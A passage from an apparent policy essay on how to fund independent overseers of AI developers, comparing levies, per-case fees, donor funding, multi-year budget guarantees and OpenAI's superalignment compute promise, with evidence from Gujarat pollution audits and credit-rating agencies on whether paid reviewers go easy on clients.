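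The Commission appealed (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*). At the end of March 2026, both appeals were pending, along with nine other cases over fees for later years. Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in court. One of the newer complaints is that the cap on the fee is worked out from the profits of a whole corporate group (MLex, 2026, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*).

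Meanwhile, the European Commission levied €54.8 million in 2025 for the following year's work, and every provider still paid by the December 31 deadline. In the same month, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. Companies that object to this levy have to go to court and pay while they wait, whereas a body funded by a multi-year guarantee would have to sue if it went unpaid.

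### Charging for each case

The DSA also created a market for settling small disputes. Under Article 21, a user who disagrees with a platform's decision can take it to a certified dispute settlement body of their choice, which charges the platform. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, began with money from Meta's trust. *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes a non-renewable, irrevocable grant to cover the Centre's costs until fees could support it. Gradoni and Ortolani put the grant at $15 million in *Vying for the Scales*. The Oversight Board announced that the trust would give no more. RTÉ reported that by May 2026 the Centre was running on fees it charged social media companies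 for each case.

This avoids the replenishment problem. Meta's prepaid money got the Centre started, and when it ran low, the Centre could turn to parties with a legal duty to pay instead of asking Meta for a second grant.

The platforms cannot negotiate the Centre's fees as an ordinary client would. The Centre cannot set them freely either. Coimisiún na Meán found that the proposed fees did not exceed the Centre's estimated costs, and it checks them regularly. Under Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure*, users at first paid €5, which the Centre refunded if they won, but it has since dropped that charge.

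Appeals Centre Europe's caseload has grown quickly. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit, and nearly 10,300 decisions. The report gives no income or costs, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether fees cover the Centre's costs. If each decision brought in €100, a figure used here only for illustration, the Centre would have earned about €1 million in the year, enough for a small office but not for a large staff of reviewers. A body paid by the case must charge enough per case to cover the staff it needs in quiet months too.

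The Centre's remit covers six services, but three of them, Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, accounted for 82% of eligible disputes. If fees depend on the number of cases, Meta is by far the Centre's largest payer. A voluntary body with one client that large would be in a weak position, but the Centre is better protected because users bring the cases and the law obliges Meta to deal with them.

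Fees per case create a different temptation, to side with complainants, because the Centre earns more when more people complain and people may prefer a body that tends to take their side. So far, there is only limited evidence that this happens. Where it could review the content, the Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to remove one and 35% of account suspensions. These rates would probably vary less if it simply sided with complainants. Coimisiún na Meán also found that the staff's pay did not depend on the number of disputes or their outcome.

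Critics have focused more on people than on fees. The Centre's founding directors, Cherine Chalaby, Catherine O'Regan and Marie Wieck, were all trustees of Meta's trust when it applied for certification. Gradoni and Ortolani argue that people and companies linked to Meta planned and set up the Centre, so its ties to Meta go beyond the grant. The regulator was satisfied that the Centre was independent of Meta. Three directors with no links to social media companies joined in 2025, after Wieck left, and took three of the five seats. The regulator then considered the Centre independent of the trust as well. The change was sensible, given Meta's continuing hold over the trustees.

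Appeals Centre Europe has a secure income, but platforms often do not supply the evidence it needs. In 72% of its decisions, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content in question. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms also do not always act on the Centre's decisions. After making more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three civil society groups, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

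A reviewer of frontier models could adopt the default rule. If a developer withheld access to a model, the reviewer would report that it could not confirm the developer's safety claims, and the developer would bear the consequences. This would work only if someone with power over the release, such as a regulator or the company's board, treated the missing evidence as a failed review.

The Centre's fee would be harder to apply to AI developers. The Centre's cases are small and numerous, so losing a few barely affects its income. A developer might release only a handful of major models in a year, each needing weeks of expensive testing. A body funded only by those reviews would depend on a few large payments and would lose income whenever a developer delayed a release, even if safety required the delay. A yearly levy for the fixed costs, with a smaller charge for each review, would avoid most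 of this problem.

### Donors in place of companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks without human help, relies on donations. It has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so a developer cannot threaten to withhold the next contract. Its largest early grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many donors for selected charities. This arrangement required no law, and METR could begin years before any government decided how to regulate frontier models.

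METR's policy prevents developers from using payment as leverage, but METR still depends on the free model access and computing credits it accepts from them. A developer unhappy with one evaluation could allow less time for the next.

Donors may have their own interest in what evaluators find. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longstanding donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. A donor who owns part of one developer could gain if an evaluator treated that developer gently or its rivals harshly. Other donors may own no shares but hold firm views about how dangerous AI is, and evaluators hoping for another grant may learn which findings please them.

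An evaluator can do more about these risks than an oversight body can do about its only funder. The evaluator can publish its donors' holdings in AI companies, refuse money from people with large stakes, and limit any one donor to, say, a fifth of its budget. Having donors with different views also makes it harder for any one of them to dictate the results. If the evaluator publishes its tests and data, outsiders can check whether its findings follow from the evidence.

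Philanthropic funding is less likely to last, since many donors prefer starting new projects to paying for the tenth year of an old one. It can keep a research group going, but a government that wanted every major model reviewed could hardly rely on donors who may lose interest.

### Paying auditors of frontier models

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern auditors, who check a developer's safety claims and practices from outside. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, calls for rigorous third-party checks based on secure access to information that developers do not publish. It distinguishes several levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous verification that could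 withstand attempts at deception.

The deeper levels make payment a harder problem. An auditor who examines one model for two weeks can drop a difficult client, but one who works inside a company all year needs more staff, earns more from that client and has more to lose if the contract ends.

Another group of proposals would have the government license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and supervises. Fathom, a nonprofit, has since promoted a version for AI that uses independent verification organisations. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies and given some protection in lawsuits to developers they certified.

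A licence sets a minimum standard, but the developer still picks the verifier and pays it. Verifiers then compete for clients, and a developer that wants an easy review will look for the least demanding verifier. The government can counter this by withdrawing licences, provided it has enough skilled staff to notice when a verifier has become too lenient. Those staff need a budget that the verifiers they supervise do not control.

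Audits in which the company hires the auditor are closer to happening. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement puts into practice the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike the accord, the law makes audits compulsory, but both leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

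Under either arrangement, a developer may respond to a damaging report by changing auditors, or by offering the same auditor less work and less money in the next contract. A licence or a public standard limits how far an auditor can go to accommodate the developer, but the auditor still has a financial reason to please it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the reviewer |
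|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Public companies and broker-dealers | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval | Nobody; the PCAOB has the task by law |
| DSA supervisory fee | Large platforms and search engines | The European Commission, up to the cap | Nobody; the Commission has the task by law |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Platforms, for each case | The Centre, within its costs | The user |
| METR | Donors | The donors, grant by grant | METR, if the developer gives access |
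| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer and the verifier | The developer, from those with a licence |
| White House accord and Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer and the auditor | The developer |

A levy could change the last two rows without changing much else. Developers would pay into a common fund by formula, and an independent administrator would choose each auditor, set the fee and pay it. The developer would still have to give the auditor access, but it could not use money to reward a favorable report or punish a critical one. Researchers tested much the same arrangement with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

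American securities law offers a cheaper compromise. Public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB's levy pays only for inspecting those auditors' work. A similar inspector for AI could reexamine a sample of audits each year and fine or bar audit firms that had overlooked serious problems. Auditors would still have a conflict of interest, but they would risk more by giving in to it. The inspector would also need far fewer people than a body that audited every model itself, which matters while experts in testing frontier models are scarce.

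### Laws, politicians and reluctant payers

A single developer cannot create a levy for its own oversight body, because a levy needs a rule-maker. Its rivals would also reasonably object to paying for a board that reviewed only that developer's models. A levy therefore suits a reviewer with the same duties towards the whole industry better than it suits a body like Meta's board, which began as one company's project.

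The doubts that Schuett and colleagues raised about state funding in 2023 have held up well for boards that companies set up voluntarily. Governments have shown more interest in supervising companies themselves, or in making them hire auditors, than in paying for companies' own boards. But ChatGPT now falls under the DSA, which gives Europe a legal way to collect public charges from a frontier developer. Lawmakers there could extend it to the review of models.

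The danger of political cuts is harder to answer. The people who approve a levy may dislike regulation, or listen to companies that complain about its cost. Frontier developers are few and rich, so each would pay a large share of the levy and could afford to lobby against it. Their reviewer could end up dependent on the people who approve the levy instead of on the companies.

Yet politicians and companies threaten a reviewer in different ways. A company can react privately and immediately to a single finding about one of its products. The SEC had to vote on the PCAOB's budget and publish its order, and its cut applied to the whole organisation, not to the inspection of a particular firm. Lawmakers could further reduce the danger from politicians by setting a minimum budget in law for several years at a time and letting the reviewer keep part of any surplus as a reserve. The DSA's practice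 of deducting surpluses from later fees saves the platforms money but leaves the supervisor more exposed if a future Commission wants to charge less.

Without a law, developers could create a weaker levy by contract. The six companies in the White House accord might each agree to pay a fixed share into a fund for five years and let an independent administrator hire the auditors. If one left early, it could owe a penalty to cover part of its missing payments. After five years, though, they would all have to agree to pay again.

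## The case for a guaranteed budget and a separate staff

Trusts and levies take money out of the company's control. Supporters of a guaranteed budget would leave the money in the company's accounts, as long as the oversight body decides how to spend it and employs its own staff.

### Why the company might keep the money

Managers can use an oversight body's budget to punish its reviewers only when they have a decision to make about it, such as whether to approve a total, fill a post or pay a bill. If a company reconsiders the budget every quarter, its managers make sixteen of these decisions in four years, plus one for each request for extra money. Under a four-year guarantee, they make one, before the body has found anything. If the body can also hire people and commission work without asking permission, managers have few other spending decisions they could use against it.

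A hostile company also has other ways to hamper reviewers. It can answer their questions late, or announce a product before they have heard of it. Appeals Centre Europe has a secure income but often has to decide cases by default because it doesn't receive the disputed posts, and more money would not change that. A company will accept only so many limits on itself, so supporters of a guaranteed budget would rather press for staff, access and powers than for moving cash.

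Locking money away also has a cost. Suppose a company puts six years of a $20 million annual budget into a trust up front, and the money would have earned six percentage points more a year in the company's own business. The trust's balance averages about $60 million, so the company gives up roughly $3.6 million a year. Six trustees at the base rates in Meta's trust add $1.2 million a year. The total is nearly a quarter of the body's annual budget, and could have paid for more staff or testing. The expense would be trivial for the largest developers, so this argument applies mainly to smaller ones.

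Money left with the company is exposed to bankruptcy, new owners and broken promises, so the case for a guarantee depends on making the promise hard to break. American securities law already gives similar protection to one group of overseers, the directors who supervise a company's accounts.

### The audit committee's right to spend

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's financial reporting and its outside auditor. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee" to pay the auditor and any advisers the committee employs. The company keeps the money until a bill arrives, but management does not decide how much the committee may spend.

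In the Federal Register (2003), the SEC explained its rule for putting this into practice. It reasoned that if management controlled the payments, the committee and its advisers might be less willing to confront management over a disagreement. The SEC asked whether it should cap the amount a committee could demand. Most who commented on this opposed a cap, arguing that committee members' duties to the company and supervision by the other directors would prevent abuse, and the SEC set no limit. It also extended the funding to the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, which the act had left out. Without this change, a committee that could hire a law firm might still have needed management's permission to pay for a meeting.

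Under the current text of eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the committee also chooses the auditor and sets its pay, and the auditor reports directly to the committee. Members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company, even through a spouse or a firm in which they are partners. The committee must also set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously. The SEC had noted that audit committees rely on management for information, and that managers may have little incentive to report their own questionable practices.

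Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks the rule, after giving it a chance to fix the violation. Delisting would cost shareholders far more than an adviser's fee, so a manager would be foolish to risk it by refusing to pay.

An AI developer could copy much of this in a contract. Its oversight body would decide what advice it needed and hire the advisers, and the developer would pay for the advisers and the body's running costs. The contract could also ban other payments to members and let employees contact the body in confidence. A committee of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, could adopt the wording almost unchanged.

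The case for unlimited spending is weaker when the body is outside the company. Audit committee members must be directors, so they owe duties to the company whose money they spend. Members of an outside body may owe it no such duties, and their public purpose may lead them to order another month of tests that delays a profitable release. A developer could reasonably ask for a spending ceiling, or for an arbitrator to settle disputes over unusually large requests. The ceiling should be well above the body's expected costs so that it doesn't become the body's regular budget.

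A private promise also has no stock exchange to enforce it. Section 301 deals with payments, but testers of a frontier model also need access to the model and the computing power to run it. Most listed companies have had to comply with the audit committee rule since 2004, so an overseer's right to spend company money is workable. The rule's existence does not show how often committees use that right against management's wishes.

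### What a guarantee has to specify

A multi-year guarantee needs a floor below which the budget cannot fall. A dollar amount is easy to check, but a percentage is harder because the company must also say what total it applies to, when it will measure that total, and over what period it will pay. The guarantee should also name the recipient, or the company can count money it spends on related work elsewhere toward the floor.

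The floor also has to rise over time, which is called indexation. With 3% inflation, a flat $20 million will buy in five years only what $17.3 million buys today. An index of wages would suit a budget spent mostly on staff. Computing needs a different one, because a developer's total can grow several times over in a few years. If a fixed amount of computing starts as a share s of the company's total, and that total is multiplied by g every year, then after t years

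share = s / g^t

If an oversight body is guaranteed a fixed amount of computing that starts at 20% of the company's total, and that total doubles every year, the body's share falls to 1.25% after four years. Tying the guarantee to the company's current computing would keep the share constant.

Payment in advance gives the oversight body time to resist pressure from the company. If each year's money arrives in January, in an account the body controls, the body can keep paying its staff for months while it argues with the company over the next payment. It also has less to lose if the company goes bankrupt.

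The notice period for a funding cut should be at least as long as the body's commitments to its people. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, so a similar body would need three years' notice. A rolling guarantee can provide this. Suppose a company promises four years of funding and adds another year every January. If it declines to add a year, the body still has three years of funding left. A rolling guarantee also avoids much of the pressure that builds towards the end of a fixed term, although a company can still abandon the body by letting the guarantee run out.

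The guarantee must also specify who sets the amount above the floor. The body could propose a budget each year, which the company would have to fund unless an arbitrator they had both agreed on found it unreasonable. The burden would then be on the company to justify a cut.

Finally, the body needs a remedy if the company does not pay. An internal committee can hardly sue the company it belongs to, so the body should be a separate legal entity with a contract. The contract could make all the remaining payments due as soon as the company missed one. Because a lawsuit could still take years, a bank could also issue a standby letter of credit, promising for a yearly fee to pay the body if the company does not. An executive who stopped a payment would save nothing, because the bank would pay and then collect from the company. This would give the body much of the protection of a trust while leaving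 the cash in the business.

### OpenAI's promise of computing

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team's history shows what can happen to a public promise of resources when the company keeps control of them. It can't show how OpenAI would react to an unwelcome review, because the team was not an oversight body and had no power over releases.

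OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. One of them said OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing in the final year. The team got its computing through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews.

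*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them that it got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Members of the team believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

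The 1% to 2% may not be comparable with the promised 20%, because OpenAI had promised a share of the computing it had secured by July 2023. Its total may have grown since, so the team could have received more than 2% of the original amount. But Kahn's sources did compare the team's allocation with the July 2023 total, and they put it far below 20%. Most of the sources in both reports are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. Leike, however, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing.

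OpenAI could also argue that it had never promised all the computing power to this one team. In its announcement, it called the team its main bet but said it expected many others to contribute. When US senators later asked about the promise, the company described it as a commitment to AI safety over several years. OpenAI would have had less room for this argument if the guarantee had named its recipient.

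| Term | OpenAI's 2023 announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 20% of the computing secured by July 2023, with no yearly minimum | The team got far less, according to Kahn's sources |
| Indexation | None | Even a kept promise would have become a smaller share as OpenAI's computing grew |
| Payment in advance | None | OpenAI set the team's allocation every quarter |
| Notice before cuts | None | OpenAI disbanded the team soon after both leaders left |
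| Who sets the amount | Not stated | Senior managers decided, including on requests for more |
| Remedy | None | Leike complained internally, then resigned |

The team's access to computing power also depended on office politics. Sutskever had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he left the board after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources backed Leike's account of computing problems and said the problems grew worse after that dispute, while one person said the team had faced them from the start. Sources also told Kahn that nobody on the team besides Sutskever had enough influence to win its share of computing power. A guaranteed share should make such influence unnecessary.

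Without a contract to enforce, the team's members could only criticise the company publicly, which its exit agreements discouraged. According to Kahn, people leaving OpenAI had to sign terms that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it in public. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. An oversight body's contract should free its members and staff from any such restriction.

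The team did publish some research, including an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But a person familiar with its work told Kahn that the lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Supporters of a trust can cite this case as a reason not to rely on promises. Defenders of a guarantee can fairly reply that OpenAI's promise had a vague floor and none of the other five terms. It is harder for them to explain why a company would agree to those terms. Leike told the New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI could get that benefit as soon as it announced the promise, but providing the computing, potentially worth more than $1 billion, would have cost it money every year. People invited to join an oversight body have the most bargaining power before they accept, so they should insist on seeing the contract first.

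### Who the secretariat works for

Part-time members cannot make much use of a budget without staff to spend it. The secretariat of Meta's Oversight Board is a useful model because the board publishes its rules in detail. The secretariat's staff work for the trust's LLC, so Meta cannot promote, reassign or dismiss them, though there have still been layoffs.

Under the June 2025 bylaws, the secretariat must have at least an executive director and case managers. The director runs the office, chooses the staff and makes sure the board has legal, communications and logistical support and access to outside experts. The director consults the LLC's managers before filling certain senior posts. Case managers sort appeals using criteria that a committee of board members sets. They then gather information for the cases the committee selects, including from outside experts, and may take notes while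 a panel deliberates. Their work affects which facts members see, so it matters that the company under review does not employ them.

The managers (the individual trustees and the board's co-chairs) judge the director's performance. But the director answers first to the lead co-chair for carrying out the board's decisions, such as which cases to take and what to prioritise. A director responsible only to the managers might put savings or a smooth relationship with Meta ahead of a difficult case.

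The co-chairs have gained influence over the secretariat. Under the version of the LLC agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), they could interview candidates for director but not approve or reject them. They could attend the managers' meetings but not vote, and any manager could make them leave. Under the 2025 bylaws, they help appoint, review and remove the director and set the budget. Meta appoints the trustees, who control the money, so this change gives more say to people Meta did not choose for that role.

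The 2023 agreement also shows how to give a body the right to spend its funds. When the board needs to pay staff or commission research, the director prepares an instruction for the individual managers to sign. Once they sign, the corporate manager, which handles the LLC's finances, must make the payment if the LLC has enough money and the payment complies with the agreement and with laws on sanctions, money laundering and bribery. A developer that held the body's money itself could bind its finance department in the same way.

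Meta still sees these plans. The Oversight Board's agreement requires the managers, director and co-chairs to meet Meta at least twice a year to discuss matters such as staffing and spending projections. They may not discuss individual cases or make formal decisions at these meetings, and what Meta tells them does not bind the LLC. The meetings help the secretariat prepare for changes to Meta's products. They also bring the people who plan the board's spending together with the company that will decide on its next payment, and a company would have less influence at such meetings if it had made a binding guarantee of funding.

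Two thirds of the board's members can amend the bylaws' rules on the secretariat with the consent of the individual managers, and Meta has no veto. Another company could adopt this amendment rule without setting up a trust.

### Axon's board and its outside staff

Axon's former ethics board was a much smaller operation. Its members earned little, kept in informal contact between official meetings, and published two annual reports. They relied on the Policing Project for staff work, which gave them help from people outside Axon at a scale that suited an advisory board.

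This support gave the board no say when Axon announced its school drones in 2022. The Policing Project could help members study a proposal, write about it and publicize their objections, and it published the statement by the nine members who resigned. It could not make Axon delay the announcement or tell members about the drones in advance. A board with Meta's $20 million budget but the same powers would have had the same problem.

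A contract could have addressed this at little cost. For example, Axon could have agreed to give the board 60 days to review any new weapon before announcing it. Axon could still have overruled the board, but only after hearing its argument. Instead, the members' main means of protest was to leave, which ended their oversight. Later that year, Axon announced a new advisory council to comment on a limited number of products, as Schuett and colleagues note.

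Axon's case supports the view that secure funding matters less than access and powers. It also limits the case for a separate staff, because the board already had help from outside the company, and independent staff can investigate only what they know about.

### Support that only the company can provide

Even Meta's Oversight Board, which has its own staff and a trust to pay them, depends on Meta for in-kind support. The board's bylaws require Meta to provide at least an operations case manager, a policy liaison, enough legal specialists, and a product manager and engineers to support the board's systems. Meta also maintains the web page for appeals and the tool members use to read case files. Apart from a few named roles, the bylaws don't specify how many people or hours Meta must provide, so Meta can change how much help it gives.

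For every case the board selects, Meta must supply the post, where it appeared, basic information about the user, the history of the case and the reasons for Meta's decision. The board can ask for more, such as how many people saw the post or examples of similar ones. Meta may refuse these further requests on legal or technical grounds, or if it decides that the board does not reasonably need the information, even when the request concerns Meta's own conduct.

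Meta needs the individual managers' consent to amend these commitments, and the consent of two thirds of the board's members to take away an authority the board already has. But it can reassign people or answer more slowly without any amendment. A company could better protect its overseer by promising minimum staffing and response times, letting an outside arbitrator rule on refusals, and allowing the overseer to publish a list of unanswered requests.

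Reviewers of frontier models depend on the company even more than Meta's board does. The board can read a disputed post without special equipment and ask outside experts about the language or region, but testers have to run an unreleased model to learn what it can do. They could rent computing power elsewhere, but a developer would have good reason not to send its newest model to an outside data centre, where someone might steal it. Testing on the developer's own machines is safer, but the reviewers then compete for chips with the company's research and product teams, as OpenAI's superalignment team did.

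A guaranteed budget for such a body therefore needs a separate list of in-kind support. The list should say which models reviewers can test, including any that the developer uses only internally, and how long before a release they get access. It should specify the type of chip as well as the number of computing hours, because 10,000 hours on chips that run at a quarter of the expected speed are enough for only 2,500 hours of the planned testing. Reviewers also need reserved computing capacity, or at least the same priority as the developer's own researchers, and engineers to help when a test fails for technical reasons.

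When a developer fails to provide the support it promised, testers should be compensated with time as well as money. If a developer agrees to a six-week review before release, the six weeks should begin when the testers have the right model working on the promised chips, and should pause whenever they lose access. A developer that provided slow machines or late answers would delay its own release.

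## Does control of next year's money change what reviewers find?

The case for trusts, levies and guarantees depends on whether reviewers go easier on a company that controls their future income. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, where researchers could compare paid reviewers' reports with the facts or with another reviewer's opinion.

### Why a reviewer might go easy without being told to

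A company does not have to ask for a favourable report. It is enough that the reviewer expects the company to decide on the next contract and thinks a harsh report would hurt the chances of getting it. In the research on auditors that Hope and Langli (2007), in *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, review, the auditor weighs future fees against the possible damage from lawsuits and a lost reputation. Hope and Langli add professional ethics as a further restraint. Put as a formula, a soft report pays when

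d × V > q × L + c

where V is the value of the future work, d is how much a soft report raises the chance of getting it, q is the chance that someone exposes the report, L is what exposure would cost the reviewer, and c is how much the reviewer minds signing something untrue.

Suppose a reviewer hopes for three more years of work at $100,000 a year, and a soft report would raise the chance of renewal from 60% to 80%. The expected gain from writing one is $60,000. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost the reviewer $500,000, the expected loss is only $25,000, and the reviewer has to rely on conscience to resist softening the report. If the chance of exposure were 20%, the expected loss would be $100,000, which is more than the expected gain.

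A levy or a well-funded trust reduces d because the company has less control over the reviewer's income. Repeating some of the reviewer's tests increases q, and this can work no matter who pays the reviewer.

Reviewers can go easy on a company by softening a finding, avoiding a subject, or working so slowly that the company releases a model before the review arrives. A softened finding is the easiest to detect because someone can compare it with the facts, while an avoided subject leaves no finding to compare. The body can also become milder while every member reports what they believe, if the company prefers agreeable people and blunt ones leave or never apply.

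### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for some plants but not others.

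Under the existing rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even under these rules, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements for what they were paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

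The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose which plants would get the new rules. After they removed ineligible plants, 233 were in the treatment group and 240 in the control group.

For the treatment plants, the researchers picked each auditor at random and paid the fee from a central pool. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average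 at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants to find out how honest auditors were under the old rules. For particulate matter in the air, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

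Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%. But 39% of the treatment auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings, so some cheating probably continued.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant in the treatment group than at one in the control group. These firms could measure pollution accurately but often didn't under the old rules, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

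About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit. Honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had ignored them. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped these, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

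### How much of the effect came from payment

Nobody can say how much of the 80% came from changing who paid, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

Auditors in the treatment group reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, their reported readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. That comparison was not randomised and depends on assumptions about trends over time, but it suggests that rewarding accuracy helped. The evidence that back-checks helped is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might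 check there too.

The extra income alone probably did little to make auditors more honest. Firms that audited both treatment and control plants had that income at both, yet they reported more honestly at the treatment plants. The higher fee may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator dropped them.

The parts also depend on each other. If plants had kept the right to choose their auditors, they could have picked lenient ones and let the central pool pay. Central payment with random assignment takes away an auditor's reason to please the plant, but without back-checks the auditor could still keep the fee and skip the measurements.

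A common fund for auditing frontier models would therefore copy only part of what worked in Gujarat if developers still chose their auditors, or if nobody repeated any of the auditors' tests. Repeating tests would also catch less than it did in Gujarat, where auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants against legal limits, because people who test a frontier model have to decide what to look for. A second team could discover that a tester had misreported a result but might not notice a problem the tester had never looked for.

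Assigning a new auditor every year would also be wasteful where each one needs months to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They also warn that their experiment lasted only two years, and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### When a rating agency changed who paid

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

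They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond, which removes any change in the bond market that affected both. If S and M are the average ratings from S&P and Moody's, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the switch, the effect is

(S₂ − M₂) − (S₁ − M₁)

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but afterwards the difference disappeared. On average, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth about $51,000 a year to an issuer in 1974.

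This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to measuring the effect of payment, because what changed was who paid. But S&P chose to switch, and the higher ratings weren't necessarily worse, since its analysts might have been too strict before. That explanation is less likely because Jiang and colleagues found higher ratings only for bonds with large expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had just been correcting its earlier strictness, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

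Later research supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, dissents in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It concluded that charging issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the possible conflict of interest. It found that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. A conflicted reviewer can therefore still provide good information, but this finding does not rule out inflated ratings. If an agency raised every rating by one category, the safest bonds would still have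 the highest ratings.

A ranking might be enough for an investor choosing between bonds. A reviewer of frontier models usually has to judge whether one model is safe enough to release, so leniency would matter even if the reviewer ranked all models correctly.

### Fees and warnings from financial auditors

Financial auditors face a similar test when a client is in trouble. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can stay in business must say so in the audit report, a warning known as a going-concern opinion. Clients dislike these warnings because they can scare off lenders and make the trouble worse. If fees compromise auditors, those who earn the most from a struggling client should be less likely to issue them.

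DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern opinions and what distressed American companies paid their auditors, whether for the audit, for other services such as consulting, or in total. One explanation is that auditors of large public companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

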